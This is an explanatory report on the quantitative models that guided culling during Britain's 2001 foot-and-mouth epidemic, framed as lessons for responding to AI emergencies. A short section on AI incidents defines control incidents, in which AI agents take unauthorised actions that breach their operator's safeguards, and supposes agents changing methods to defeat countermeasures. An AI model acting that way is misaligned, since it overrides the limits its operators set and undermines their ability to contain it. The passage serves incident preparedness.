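# Fast quantitative models in AI emergencies: lessons from Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic

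## The 2001 epidemic and the question it raises for AI emergencies

Officials facing a fast-growing emergency usually have to act before they know how large it is. They can use a mathematical model to estimate how many cases to expect next month, and how many fewer there would be if the government did something drastic now. But they have as little evidence for judging the model as for judging the emergency. Britain was in this position in March 2001, during an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock. Models built within days helped persuade the government to slaughter the animals on farms next to infected ones, without waiting for signs of disease. Vets, statisticians, lawyers and official inquiries have argued about that decision ever since.

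Expectations changed quickly that month. On 4 March, with 69 outbreaks confirmed, the agriculture ministry advised that the disease might peak by the end of the week, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. On 11 March the minister, Nick Brown, said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day the ministry's modelling team predicted more than 1,600 detected infected farms by early April, and many more undetected.

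### The disease and the traditional response

Foot-and-mouth disease affects pigs, cattle, sheep, goats and other ruminants. An infected animal runs a fever, then develops blisters, mostly in the mouth or on the feet. It loses condition and may go lame, and a dairy cow may never recover her full milk yield. Few adult animals die of it. The virus leaves the body in blister fluid, breath, saliva, milk, urine and dung, and a very small amount can infect another animal. It therefore spreads on boots, tyres and fodder as well as in livestock, and sometimes on the wind. In the 2001 strain, blisters appeared two or three days after infection. Animals can shed virus for some days before blisters appear, so the disease may already have spread by the time a farmer reports the first one.

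Differences between species mattered a great deal in 2001. Pigs breathe out hundreds of times more virus than cattle do. Cattle catch the airborne virus easily and show obvious signs, so an outbreak among them is easy to notice. The disease is harder to spot in sheep because their signs are mild and brief, resemble those of other sheep ailments, and appear in only a few animals in a flock at any one time. In 2001 vets typically diagnosed the disease two days after signs appeared in cattle, but five days or more after they appeared in sheep. The delay was far longer around Settle in North Yorkshire, where a haulier's truck brought the virus to a sheep farm on 19 February. Nobody noticed until early May, after cattle had gone out to graze where the sheep had been. That local outbreak affected 55 farms.

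Britain's traditional response to foot-and-mouth was "stamping out". A law of the 1880s allowed the slaughter of infected animals and their contacts, with compensation, but governments rarely used it until the big epidemics of the early 1920s, when slaughter became the standard policy. Vets killed the susceptible animals on farms officially declared to have the disease, known as infected premises. They also traced the animals, people and vehicles that had moved on and off these farms, and killed the stock on any other farm they judged to have been exposed, which they called a dangerous contact. Other nearby farms came under restrictions and regular inspection.

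Infected animals were slaughtered because a live one keeps producing virus, and even a recovered one may remain a source. Animals on traced contact farms were slaughtered because they may be incubating the disease and about to start shedding virus. The obvious alternative was vaccination, but European Union law prohibited routine vaccination and permitted emergency use only under conditions. Stamping out had also worked in 1981, when it held an outbreak on the Isle of Wight to a single farm. But it depends on finding infected farms quickly, and the ministry's contingency plans were based on no more than ten infected farms at a time.

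### How the epidemic unfolded

The virus probably reached a pig farm at Heddon-on-the-Wall, Northumberland, in early February 2001, in untreated catering waste that contained illegally imported meat. This account comes from *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), the report of the independent Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, which Iain Anderson chaired at the Prime Minister's request. The wind then most likely carried the virus to sheep on a farm five kilometres away. Sixteen of those sheep went to Hexham market on 13 February. A dealer bought ten of them and took them to Longtown market in Cumbria two days later. By 23 February, at least 24,500 sheep had passed through Longtown, where they might have been exposed to the virus, and buyers had taken them all over the country.

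Meanwhile, pigs from Heddon had gone to an abattoir in Essex, where a vet raised the alarm on 19 February. Laboratory tests confirmed foot-and-mouth on 20 February. By that evening, at least 57 farms had the virus. The government banned livestock movements nationally at five in the afternoon on 23 February. The ministry later estimated that the disease reached another 62 farms in the three days between confirmation and the ban. Roughly 120 farms therefore had the virus when the ban began, although the official count that day was six.

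The count then began to catch up, rising from 38 on 2 March to 80 on 6 March, 187 on 12 March and 394 on 20 March. It doubled in four days at the start of the month and in about a week later on. Vets ran short, and slaughter fell behind diagnosis. On 15 March the ministry approved the slaughter of sheep within three kilometres of infected premises in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland (the 3 km cull). On 23 March the government decided on the contiguous cull, the slaughter of susceptible animals on farms bordering infected premises.

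Daily new cases peaked at 50 on 30 March, when vets were confirming almost 300 a week. Cases then declined, but separate local flare-ups continued for months. The last case came on 30 September, at a farm near Appleby in Cumbria, and in January 2002 the international animal health organisation put the United Kingdom back on its list of disease-free countries.

### Scale, cost and the kinds of cull

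In all, 2,026 farms became infected premises, 893 of them in Cumbria. Published totals for the animals killed range from about four million to more than six million, mostly because they count different things. The National Audit Office counted 4.2 million animals slaughtered to control the disease, and arguments about the models concern these animals. Another 2.3 million were killed under two welfare schemes, most of them because movement restrictions had left farmers with stock they could neither move nor sell. Both figures leave out many newborn lambs and calves, because the ministry's database included their value in their mothers' and did not count them separately.

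Britain's previous serious epidemic, in 1967–68, had more infected premises (2,364) than the 2001 epidemic, but only 442,000 animals died, about a tenth of the number killed for disease control in 2001. The difference is partly because farms had grown by 2001, when each infected premises held about three times as many animals to cull. The rest is largely because vets in 2001 killed animals on thousands of farms where nobody had confirmed the disease.

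In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) used the ministry's disease control database to classify those farms. Fewer than one in five of the farms culled for disease control were infected premises.

| Category of culled farm | Why the animals died | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Infected premises | Officials declared the disease present, on clinical signs, a laboratory result or both | 2,026 |
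| Suspected cases | A vet suspected the disease but could not be certain | 250 |
| Dangerous contacts and contiguous premises | A vet judged the farm exposed, or it bordered infected premises | 5,312 |
| 3 km cull and local culls | Sheep were close to infected premises, or the farm had bought sheep at an implicated market | 3,260 |

The third row combines two policies because the records do not separate them reliably. A neighbouring farm could also be a traced contact, and officials did not always record such farms under the same heading. Any count of the contiguous cull alone is therefore approximate.

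The epidemic directly cost the public sector more than £3 billion, well over a third of it in compensation for slaughtered animals. Private businesses lost more than £5 billion, mostly in tourism, because local authorities had closed footpaths and visitors stayed away. Together these make up the commonly cited total of over £8 billion. The Treasury estimated the net loss to the economy at under £2 billion, because much of the money that people did not spend in the affected areas went elsewhere in the country.

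### Three ideas from epidemic modelling

An early priority in an epidemic is to estimate the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. An outbreak shrinks as long as R stays below 1. In models of the 2001 epidemic, a case was usually a farm, not an animal. Suppose ten farms have the disease and R is 2. They infect 20 farms, which infect 40, and the fifth round of infection adds 320. If faster slaughter prevents 60% of those infections, R falls to 0.8. The ten farms then infect eight, those infect about six, and the outbreak dies out after about 50 farms in total, including the original ten.

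When R is close to 1, an error of 0.2 in estimating it can lead a modeller to predict growth when cases will decline. With R at 1.1, ten new cases per round of infection become 26 after ten rounds; with R at 0.9, they fall to three or four. R depends not only on the virus but also on how quickly vets find and kill infected herds and how many susceptible farms are within reach. Tildesley and colleagues note that killing the animals on an uninfected farm can also lower R locally, because it leaves the virus fewer farms to infect, although this was not an explicit aim of the 2001 culls.

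R is an average, and what happens to any particular farm depends on chance. Tildesley and colleagues used a stochastic model, which includes that chance. It calculates a rate of infection between each infectious farm and each susceptible one, based on the animals each farm holds and the distance between them. It then uses random draws to determine which infections happen, so two runs from the same start produce different epidemics.

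Runs with identical settings can differ greatly. If R is 2 and the number of farms that each farm infects varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution, the simplest assumption), one infected farm has a probability of e⁻², or about 14%, of infecting no others. About one run in seven then ends at the first farm, while others grow into major epidemics. Modellers therefore run a stochastic model many times (10,000 times in some of these simulations) and look at the range of outcomes.

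A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened under a policy that nobody followed. The National Audit Office reprinted an example that a team at Imperial College London prepared on 29 March 2001. The team projected that new cases would rise to around 400 a day if slaughter went on taking several days. It projected that they would fall quickly if slaughter took place within 24 hours on infected premises and within 48 hours on neighbouring farms. We can compare the second projection with the cases that followed, but we can't check the first because the government changed its policy. Any estimate of how many farms the cull saved depends on the difference between two such projections, one of which can never be checked against actual cases.

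### AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Official definitions differ. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in 2024. The paper defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

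*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead defines a control incident by the conduct of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. In a control incident, agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so breach the limits or safeguards their operator has set. This excludes cases where an attacker directs an AI system to do damage, which the broader definition covers.

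An incident is fast-moving when it can grow substantially in the time investigators need to find out how far it has spread. Foot-and-mouth met that test in early March 2001, when the count of infected premises doubled in four days and the laboratory could need four days to clear a suspected case. Incidents involving software can grow much faster, since an agent or an intruder with the right access can act on many machines within minutes. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, reports warnings from security experts that AI increasingly lets hackers outpace the people who protect American computer systems. The draft US plan described in that article grades cyber incidents on six levels, several of which depend on an incident's likely consequences, so an official who grades an incident in its first hour has to forecast them. The official must then choose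 among containment actions, which are steps that limit the spread, such as isolating systems, revoking access or suspending a service.

Governments have started to prepare for such events. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures in October 2026. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that the plans include new incident response and changes to legislation.

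The 2001 epidemic is a useful comparison for these plans because it required a similar decision. Known cases lagged well behind actual cases, each case could cause more, and the strongest measures fell on farms that might have been healthy, much as suspending a service hurts users whom an incident has not affected. The epidemic also produced case data, forecasts with known dates, official inquiries and years of reanalysis, which show what the models contributed and where they went wrong. But the analogy may fail. Farms stay where they are, and a human attacker or a capable AI agent might deliberately change its methods in response to countermeasures, which a virus cannot do. A suspended service can also be restored, unlike a slaughtered herd. Each part of the comparison needs to be tested separately before anyone relies on it.

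## How the three transmission models worked

Modellers used three main models to compare control policies in the spring of 2001. The models differed mostly in how much detail they included about farms and the routes of infection between them. The Imperial College model described the average course of the epidemic with a small set of equations. The Cambridge-Edinburgh model simulated every livestock farm in Great Britain. InterSpread, which the ministry's veterinary side used, also simulated individual farms but modelled each route separately.

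### The Imperial College model

Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson published the Imperial model online in *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* on 12 April 2001, about three weeks after the government decided on the contiguous cull. The model is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same epidemic. It sorts farms into groups, such as susceptible, incubating, infectious and slaughtered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day.

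The simplest model of this type has a single equation for new infections:

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

S is the number of susceptible farms, I the number of infectious farms and N the total. β is the number of farms that one infectious farm would infect per day if every other farm were susceptible. The equation treats all farms as equally exposed, so a sick flock in Cumbria threatens a farm in Kent as much as the farm next door. This describes the epidemic poorly, because the disease spread mostly over short distances once livestock movements had stopped.

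The Imperial team therefore also tracked pairs of neighbouring farms. In simplified form, the equation becomes:

new infections per day = τ × [SI] + β × S × I / N

[SI] is the number of neighbouring pairs in which one farm is susceptible and the other infectious, and τ is the daily rate of infection across each such pair. The second term now covers only infections beyond the neighbourhood. Pairs matter because an outbreak soon leaves few susceptible farms nearby. In an invented example, 1,000 farms have six neighbours each, and 100 of the farms are infectious while the rest are susceptible. If the infectious farms were scattered at random, each would have about 5.4 susceptible neighbours, so [SI] would be 540. If they were clustered and had only three susceptible neighbours each, [SI] would be 300, and local infections would occur at just over half the rate.

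The number of pairs also changes daily, and that change depends on groups of three. When a farm with an infectious neighbour on one side and a susceptible neighbour on the other catches the disease, a new susceptible-infectious pair appears. Tracking threes exactly would require tracking fours, and so on without end. Modellers cut the chain short by estimating the threes from the pairs:

[SSI] ≈ ((n − 1) / n) × [SS] × [SI] / S

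where n is the number of neighbours per farm. A further correction allows for triangles, in which all three farms are neighbours of one another. This technique, known as moment closure, is the model's approximation for local clustering. It leaves a computer with a short list of equations to solve, so testing a policy takes one quick run instead of thousands.

The team estimated how fast the disease was spreading from the first two months of the epidemic, and gave the model different patterns of contact between farms before and after the movement ban. They then tried out control policies. Faster slaughter of animals with suspected infection slowed the simulated epidemic, but rapid control needed something more drastic, such as culling or vaccinating in a ring around each outbreak. Culling worked better than vaccination. The best combination, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions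 for foot and mouth disease*, was slaughter within 24 hours on infected farms and within 48 hours in a ring of 1.5 kilometres around them. The magazine reported that the disease would then affect only 16% of British farms. (The actual culls for disease control reached about 6% of livestock holdings.)

The ring in these equations is abstract because the model contains no map. It can't show which farms lie inside a given ring, or whether a river or a moor separates two of them. It also has no chance events, which matters little when hundreds of farms have the disease but a great deal when only three do. The first version also left out the mix of species on each farm. *Lessons to be learned from foot and mouth outbreaks*, written by vets in Vet Times, calls that a serious error, because cattle, sheep and pigs differ so much in how much virus they shed and how much it takes to infect them. It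 also quotes a modeller's later remark that the first Imperial model was "necessarily a crude approximation".

The team dealt with part of this criticism within months. In a second analysis, *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies*, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson used data on all livestock farms. They found that species mix, animal numbers and the number of separate parcels of land in a farm were central to explaining why transmission was more intense in some regions than others. With those factors in the model, they still concluded that extended culling had been essential to the degree of control Britain achieved, and that rigorous use of the most efficient measures earlier would have made the epidemic substantially smaller.

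### The Cambridge-Edinburgh model

In *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic* (2001), Matt Keeling, Mark Woolhouse and colleagues built a stochastic model that simulates each farm individually. Its input was a list of livestock farms with the location of each farmhouse, the area of the farm and the number of animals of each species. The full list has 188,496 farms, of which 142,496 were in the June 2000 farm census.

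At the centre of the model is one equation for the rate at which an infectious farm infects a susceptible one:

rate = susceptibility of the target farm × transmissibility of the source farm × K(distance)

The transmission kernel, K, describes how the risk of infection falls with distance. The team estimated it from contact tracing, in which vets worked out where each farm had probably caught the disease. This kernel has a long tail, meaning that most infections are local but a few spread a long way. Even a perfect cull around an infected farm would miss an infection that had already reached a farm 40 kilometres away.

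In the 2001 version, a farm's susceptibility and transmissibility rose in direct proportion to its animals, so a farm with twice as many sheep was twice as easy to infect. That made infection fall too heavily on large farms. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, corrected this by raising animal numbers to powers below 1, which makes each extra animal count for less. In the corrected version:

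susceptibility = (sheep)^p_s × S_sheep + (cattle)^p_c × S_cow

transmissibility = (sheep)^q_s × T_sheep + (cattle)^q_c × T_cow

S_sheep is fixed at 1, and the value for cattle is measured relative to it. The other seven parameters come from fitting the model to data separately for each of five regions. The model excludes pigs, goats and deer.

Suppose two farms in Cumbria each have 500 sheep and 100 cattle, and one farm is infectious. The calculation below uses the 2008 paper's values for Cumbria.

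- **Target.** The sheep contribute 500^0.20 × 1, or 3.5, and the cattle 100^0.41 × 5.7, or 37.7. Susceptibility is about 41.
- **Source.** The sheep contribute 500^0.49 × 0.00083, or 0.0174, and the cattle 100^0.42 × 0.00082, or 0.0057. Transmissibility is about 0.023.
- **Distance.** Let K be 0.1. This value is invented for the example and is not an estimate for any real distance.

Multiplying the three gives a rate of about 0.095 per day. Because a rate can exceed 1, it must be converted to a probability. *Need for speed*, a later paper on making such simulations run faster, gives the standard conversion, in which the probability of infection is 1 − exp(−rate × days). For one day that is about 9%. If the source farm stays infectious for five days, the risk to its neighbour rises to 38%.

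Most of the risk in this example comes from the target farm's cattle. Without them, the farm's susceptibility would be only 3.5, and its daily risk would drop from 9% to below 1%. The parameters vary by region, however, even though Welsh and Cumbrian cows are biologically alike, so they shouldn't be read as facts about the animals. With the values for Wales and the same K, the same two farms have a daily risk of 4%, and sheep supply most of the target's susceptibility. Tildesley and colleagues attribute the regional differences partly to farming practices and partly to the way the powers approximate the effect of herd size in regions whose farms differ.

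For each simulated day, the computer adds up the rates at which all infectious farms transmit the disease to each susceptible farm, converts the total into a probability of infection, and uses a random draw to decide whether the farm is infected. Infected farms then follow a fixed timetable. In *Need for speed*, a farm incubates the disease for four days and is infectious for five. *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks*, which uses a descendant of the same model, sets incubation at five days and infectiousness at seven. At the end of the infectious period, the simulation removes the farm, along with any others that the culling policy requires. Each run produces a map and a case curve.

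These calculations take computing time. On a simulated day with 100 infectious farms, a program that checks every possible pair must calculate nearly 19 million rates, and it must repeat the process for each day of each run.

Several features of the real epidemic were hard to fit into the model. It treats a whole farm as infected at once, without gradual spread between its animals. To identify neighbouring farms, it divides the map into cells around the farmhouses, allowing for each farm's recorded area, and counts farms in touching cells as contiguous. Many British farms consist of several scattered fields, but the model gives most of these farms a single block of land, so its list of neighbours differs from the one a local vet would have drawn up.

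In the model, policy also changes at fixed times based on the events of 2001, whereas a real government facing a smaller or larger epidemic would probably have acted differently. Tildesley and colleagues acknowledge this and note that culling decisions were harder to simulate than the spread of the disease.

Keeling's group has since described its main policy comparisons on the University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease* page. If vets had killed livestock only on infected premises, more than three times as many farms would have been affected. With fast culling from the start and an earlier contiguous cull, the impact would have been about a quarter of what Britain experienced. The first scenario omits the culling of dangerous contacts, which was part of the traditional policy, as well as the contiguous cull. The threefold difference is therefore the combined effect of both culls.

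### InterSpread

Roger Morris and colleagues at Massey University in New Zealand worked with British government vets on the third model. It is also a stochastic simulation of individual farms on a map, but it models each route of infection separately instead of using one function of distance for all transmission. The user specifies the routes, such as livestock movements, vehicles and people, the wind, and unexplained local spread, each with its own frequency, range and chance of passing on the virus. The user also specifies the control effort, including how soon vets detect a case, how well they trace contacts and how many farms the slaughter teams can deal with in a day.

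Suppose a farm has a 2% risk of infection today from local spread and a 1% risk from a milk tanker (again invented numbers). Its chance of escaping both is 0.98 × 0.99, so its total risk is just under 3%. The Cambridge-Edinburgh model uses only that total. In InterSpread, the modeller can simulate the effect of disinfecting the tankers, or cut the number of slaughter teams and see a queue of infected farms build up. Those were practical questions for a ministry running short of vets.

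InterSpread needed a long list of inputs, many of which nobody could measure during the epidemic. Stevenson (2003), in *The Spatio-temporal Epidemiology of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy and Foot-and-Mouth Disease*, a thesis by a member of the Massey team, observes that vets can diagnose foot-and-mouth quickly on a farm but have difficulty judging the relative importance of the different mechanisms of transmission. A model built from those mechanisms still needs a number for each one. InterSpread's designers had also been thinking about New Zealand rather than Britain. According to *Challenges to the Application of Spatially Explicit Stochastic Simulation Models*, a review of such software, the revised version, InterSpread Plus, was meant to mimic an outbreak in New Zealand, for planning in a country that had no foot-and-mouth.

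Stevenson reports that decision makers used InterSpread extensively during the epidemic. He and Morris helped write a comparison of control strategies published in the *Veterinary Record* in 2001. Its simulations favoured pre-emptive killing of animals on high-risk farms over slaughter at infected farms alone, a result broadly in line with those of the other two models.

### How the models checked one another

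David King, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, later described how the teams divided the work. His account is in *FMD and BSE in the United Kingdom*, the National Academies' record of an American workshop. He counted four independent teams, presumably treating the Cambridge and Edinburgh groups as separate. The stochastic simulations were slow, so the modellers ran two of them on a particular scenario and compared the results. Once the results agreed, the modellers could use a faster deterministic model to run many variations of that scenario.

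Comparing the models was a sensible use of scarce time. Two groups that write their own programs are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, and if a quick approximation matches a detailed simulation on one policy, it deserves some trust on a similar policy. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an epidemic. All the teams used the same official records of farms and cases, so an error in those records would have biased every model in the same direction, as would a shared mistaken assumption about how soon an infected farm becomes infectious.

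Disagreement between the models would also have been informative, because the modellers could at least have looked for the assumption responsible. *A Comparison between Two Simulation Models for Spread of Foot-and-Mouth Disease* points out that models of this disease can differ substantially because modellers make different assumptions about the same processes.

### Fitting the models while the epidemic ran

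Each model needed values for its parameters before it could produce a forecast. The case count gives a rough first estimate of R. If cases double every D days, and each infected farm infects others about G days after catching the disease itself, R is roughly 2^(G/D). King told the American workshop that cases were doubling every nine days. If G were also nine days, R would be 2, and control measures would have to prevent half of all infections to stop the growth. If G were six days, R would be 1.6, and preventing 37% would be enough. If G were 12 days, R would be 2.5, and they would have to prevent 60%. The same case curve can therefore support quite different judgements about how drastic the response must be, depending on G, which nobody observes directly.

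The standard way to fit a farm-level model is maximum likelihood. The modeller calculates how probable the observed infections would have been under different sets of parameter values, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. Suppose three identical farms faced the same infectious neighbour yesterday, and one of them caught the disease. If each farm's daily risk was 9%, the probability that that farm would be infected and the other two would escape was 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.91, or 7%. If the risk was 33%, the probability was 15%, and no other risk gives a higher figure. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 33%, but it is based on only one infection. Estimates from the first weeks of an epidemic are also based on few infections, so they can change a lot as more cases are reported.

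A real calculation multiplies such terms together for every farm on every day. The result is always tiny because it is the probability that exactly the same farms would fall ill on exactly the same dates. These numbers are meaningful only when compared with each other, and Tildesley and colleagues note that they are hard to explain to non-mathematicians.

Keeling's group began with maximum likelihood and then adjusted the parameters until the simulated case curves resembled the real ones in each region. According to the Warwick page, this work, done "in the heat of the epidemic", was somewhat ad hoc because the team mainly wanted to produce useful predictions and did not want to be too fussy about statistical method.

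The 2008 refit replaced the adjustment by eye with a formal rule. For each region, the team compared simulations with the data on six running totals: reported farms, culled farms, and the sheep and the cattle on each of these two groups of farms. For every day from 23 February to 1 October, they took the difference between the real and simulated totals, divided it by the final real total, and squared it. They then searched for the parameters that minimised the sum of these squares. Dividing by the final total keeps the sheep counts, which run into the millions, from outweighing the count of two thousand infected farms. Using running totals means that a case reported a day or two late has little effect on the score. The rule needs data from the whole epidemic, though, and in late March 2001 the modellers had about five weeks of data, with most of the cases still to come.

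Hidden infection is also a problem for any method. When vets killed the animals on a farm before signs appeared, usually nobody found out whether the farm had been infected. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, re-estimated how transmission had changed during the epidemic. To make the calculation manageable, they assumed that such farms had not been infectious. Keeling's group later developed methods that estimate, day by day, the probability that each farm is infected but undetected. Neither approach was ready in March 2001, but the case for killing animals on neighbouring farms depended largely on how many of those farms were already infected.

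### How culling lowers R

In the Cambridge-Edinburgh framework, a farm's R is the sum of its probabilities of infecting each other farm before its own animals die. R depends on the daily rates, the number of days the farm stays infectious, and the number of susceptible farms within reach. Faster slaughter on infected farms reduces the number of infectious days. Culling on other farms removes hidden infection and reduces the number of susceptible farms.

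In an invented example, a farm infects each of its six neighbours at a rate of 0.04 per day and each of 100 more distant farms at a rate of 0.001 per day. It is infectious for three days before anyone reports the disease.

| Policy | R |
|---|---|
| Slaughter on the infected farm four days after the report | 2.2 |
| Slaughter within 24 hours | 1.3 |
| Slaughter within 24 hours, where earlier culls have removed two of the six neighbours | 1.0 |
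| Slaughter within 24 hours, and on all six neighbours within 48 hours | 0.4 |

Culling the infected farm quickly lowers R a lot but leaves it above 1, because the farm has been infectious for three days before anyone knows about the disease. The last row shows the effect of removing hidden infection. On average the farm infects 0.9 of its six neighbours. If a farm takes five days to become infectious, even a neighbour infected on the first day is only about to start spreading the virus when the slaughter team arrives. The neighbours therefore infect no other farms, and the 0.4 counts only the infections among distant farms, which can spread further. The result depends heavily on timing, because a shorter incubation period or a week-long cull would let some neighbours pass the disease on first.

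The third row shows thinning. Earlier culls have already emptied two of the six farms around this one, and its remaining neighbours are left alone. It has fewer farms to infect, so its R falls to just under 1. Thinning works mostly by killing healthy animals, so it is much harder to justify to a farmer than removing infection. The distinction also helps explain why vaccination did worse than culling in the Imperial model. Vaccination can thin out the susceptible farms, after a delay, but it does not remove hidden infection. King told the workshop that a vaccinated animal needs four to ten days to become immune, and that one already incubating the disease will still become infectious.

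Tildesley and colleagues put culls into their equations in two forms. For contiguous premises, a single number that changes over time sets how many the authorities cull for each infected farm. For dangerous contacts, the simulation draws at random, with a probability that depends on whether the infected premises really did infect the farm in question:

- if it did, the probability of a cull is 1 − f × exp(−F × rate)
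- if it did not, the probability is 1 − exp(−F × rate)

F sets the overall amount of culling, and f describes how well the vets trace infected contacts. When f is 0 they find every infected contact, and when it is 1 they do no better than picking farms by their size and distance. For the two Cumbrian farms described earlier, with a rate of 0.095 and invented values of 5 for F and 0.5 for f, the neighbour has a 69% chance of being culled if it is infected and 38% if it is healthy. The team had no separate equation for the 3 km cull and approximated it by temporarily raising the number of dangerous contacts. A model of this kind can represent good tracing, but only as a number that someone has to estimate, whereas the benefit of wide culling follows directly from the kernel.

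When R is above 1, fast and wide culling nearly always comes out better in these equations. With 100 infected farms at the start and an R of 1.3, as under the second policy in the table, the tenth round of infection alone would contain more than 1,200 farms. Under the last policy, the chain would die out after about 170 infected farms. The authorities would kill the animals on those farms and on all six neighbours of each, but that is still fewer than 1,200 farms in the entire epidemic. Culling seven farms for every case is therefore less destructive, even though about five of the seven are healthy.

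The comparison reverses if quick slaughter on infected farms already brings R well below 1. Suppose all the rates in the example were lower, so that slaughter within 24 hours gave an R of 0.8. The epidemic would then end after about 500 farms without a neighbour cull, and adding one would raise the number of farms emptied to about 930. In this example, the two policies empty the same number of farms when R is roughly 0.9. A modeller who overestimated R by a few tenths could therefore recommend the cull in good faith when leaving the neighbours alone would have killed fewer animals.

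## The farm data and disease assumptions behind the models

The inputs to the models matter as much as the equations if an error of a few tenths in R can reverse the ranking of two policies. Vets objected to many of those inputs. In *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor wrote that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the culling, and called this an abuse of models "in the interests of scientific opportunism". In *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, Thrusfield criticised the use of data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock figures, and improbable assumptions about how herds catch and emit the virus. Alex Donaldson made similar objections in Vet Times. He ran the Pirbright Laboratory, Britain's reference laboratory for the disease, and he and Paul Kitching were its two experts on the government's science group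 in 2001.

### Livestock numbers

The models took their animal numbers from the agricultural census of June 2000, eight months before the outbreak. From 1995 the ministry surveyed only a sample of the smaller holdings, according to The National Archives. The Welsh Government's *June Survey of Agriculture and Horticulture* also describes the exercise as a full census only until the mid 1990s. June counts were also a poor guide to where sheep were in February, because they include that spring's lambs, most of which have been sold by then, and because some ewes spend the winter on other people's land.

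The list of farms was uncertain too. A quarter of the farms that Keeling's group used did not appear in the June 2000 census. Chis Ster and Ferguson, at Imperial, used a list of 134,986 farms instead of 188,496, so one model of the country had 40% more farms that could catch the disease than another.

Chis Ster and Ferguson's map showed a high risk of transmission in Wales, but Wales had few cases. Keeling told them that his team had cut the number of Welsh sheep in its model by 30% and got a better geographical match. The census may well have overstated the number of sheep present in early spring, but Chis Ster and Ferguson accepted that their model might be at fault instead. Adjusting the sheep numbers to improve the match can't show which explanation is right.

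How much a 30% error in animal numbers matters depends on the equation. In the 2001 version of the Cambridge-Edinburgh model, risk rose in direct proportion to the number of animals on each farm. For two Welsh farms that keep only sheep, lowering both flock counts by 30% therefore multiplies the rate of infection between them by 0.7 × 0.7, which roughly halves it. The 2008 version raises Welsh sheep numbers to the powers 0.43 and 0.22, so the same change lowers the rate by only 21%. These powers, which correct for large farms, also make the model less sensitive to census errors.

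Fitting the model to the epidemic removes some of the remaining error. If the census overstated every flock by the same proportion, the fitted estimate of each sheep's infectiousness would be lower, and the forecasts would hardly change. Fitting can't compensate for census errors that vary from one valley to the next.

### Farms as points on a map

The transmission kernel measures distance between two points, one per farm. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* (Flood, Porphyre and colleagues, 2013) compared such points with maps of real field boundaries for Scottish farms, 107 in Aberdeenshire and 184 in Ayrshire. Most points lay within 60 metres of one of the farm's fields, but about 8% were a kilometre or more from the nearest one. Some points were only the centre of a postcode or parish. An error of a kilometre is large when, by the kernel's estimate, half of all transmission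 took place within three kilometres.

Flood and colleagues then tested several ways of guessing which farms were neighbours. They scored each method by adding the share of true neighbours it found to the share of other farms it correctly left out, and subtracting 1. A perfect method scores 1 and guesswork scores 0. Counting farms as neighbours if their points were less than a kilometre apart scored about 0.3, because it missed many real neighbours. A five-kilometre limit scored about 0.4, because it took in many farms that shared no boundary. The cells that the Cambridge-Edinburgh model drew around farmhouses, adjusted for each farm's area, did much better, at 0.62 to 0.74. So the model's list of neighbours was a fair approximation for the country as a whole, but it would have been a poor guide to which particular farms to cull. (Officials in 2001 used local maps for that.)

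Farms with scattered land were harder to represent, and the model treated most of them as a single block. Tildesley and colleagues replied that a highly fragmented farm usually had more neighbours, and so was more likely to be culled as a contiguous premises. This answers only part of the objection, because more neighbours also mean more ways to catch and pass on the disease. Flood and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fragmentation varied so much around the country that some regions did not need pre-emptive culls. A national model that leaves out this variation could lead to a policy that suits Cumbria but not other regions.

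Some vets doubted that boundaries were the right thing to measure. In *Control of foot-and-mouth disease*, a letter from seven vets that Kitching and Thrusfield also signed, Honhold, Taylor and colleagues (2011) argued from field studies of the epidemic that most infection travelled "through the gate" rather than across the fence, even between farms that shared a boundary. If so, neighbouring farms that share a contractor are much more likely to infect each other than those that share only a hedge, and even a better map would not show which farms share a contractor.

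### Traced contacts and dates of infection

Keeling's group estimated its kernel from contact tracing that overworked vets had done in the first weeks. Chis Ster and Ferguson decided not to use the traced contacts. Very few of the contacts that vets had identified early in the epidemic were still listed as confirmed in the final version of the official database, and the traced distances may have been biased.

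They estimated the kernel from the pattern of cases instead. At long distances, each doubling of the distance from an infected farm cut the risk to about a third before the movement ban and to less than a sixth afterwards. This is reassuring, since a ban on moving livestock should have made the spread more local, and they found the change without any tracing data. But the models fitted the epidemic much less well with the kernel shapes that some other analyses had used.

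This approach needs an infection date for every farm, but nobody observed those dates. *Molecular Infectious Disease Epidemiology* describes how official teams estimated the age of the oldest blisters on each infected farm. They then had to count back through the incubation period, which in cattle can last from two to 14 days. Defra (2002), the department that replaced the agriculture ministry, reported that blisters were difficult to age even on the farms where the epidemic began.

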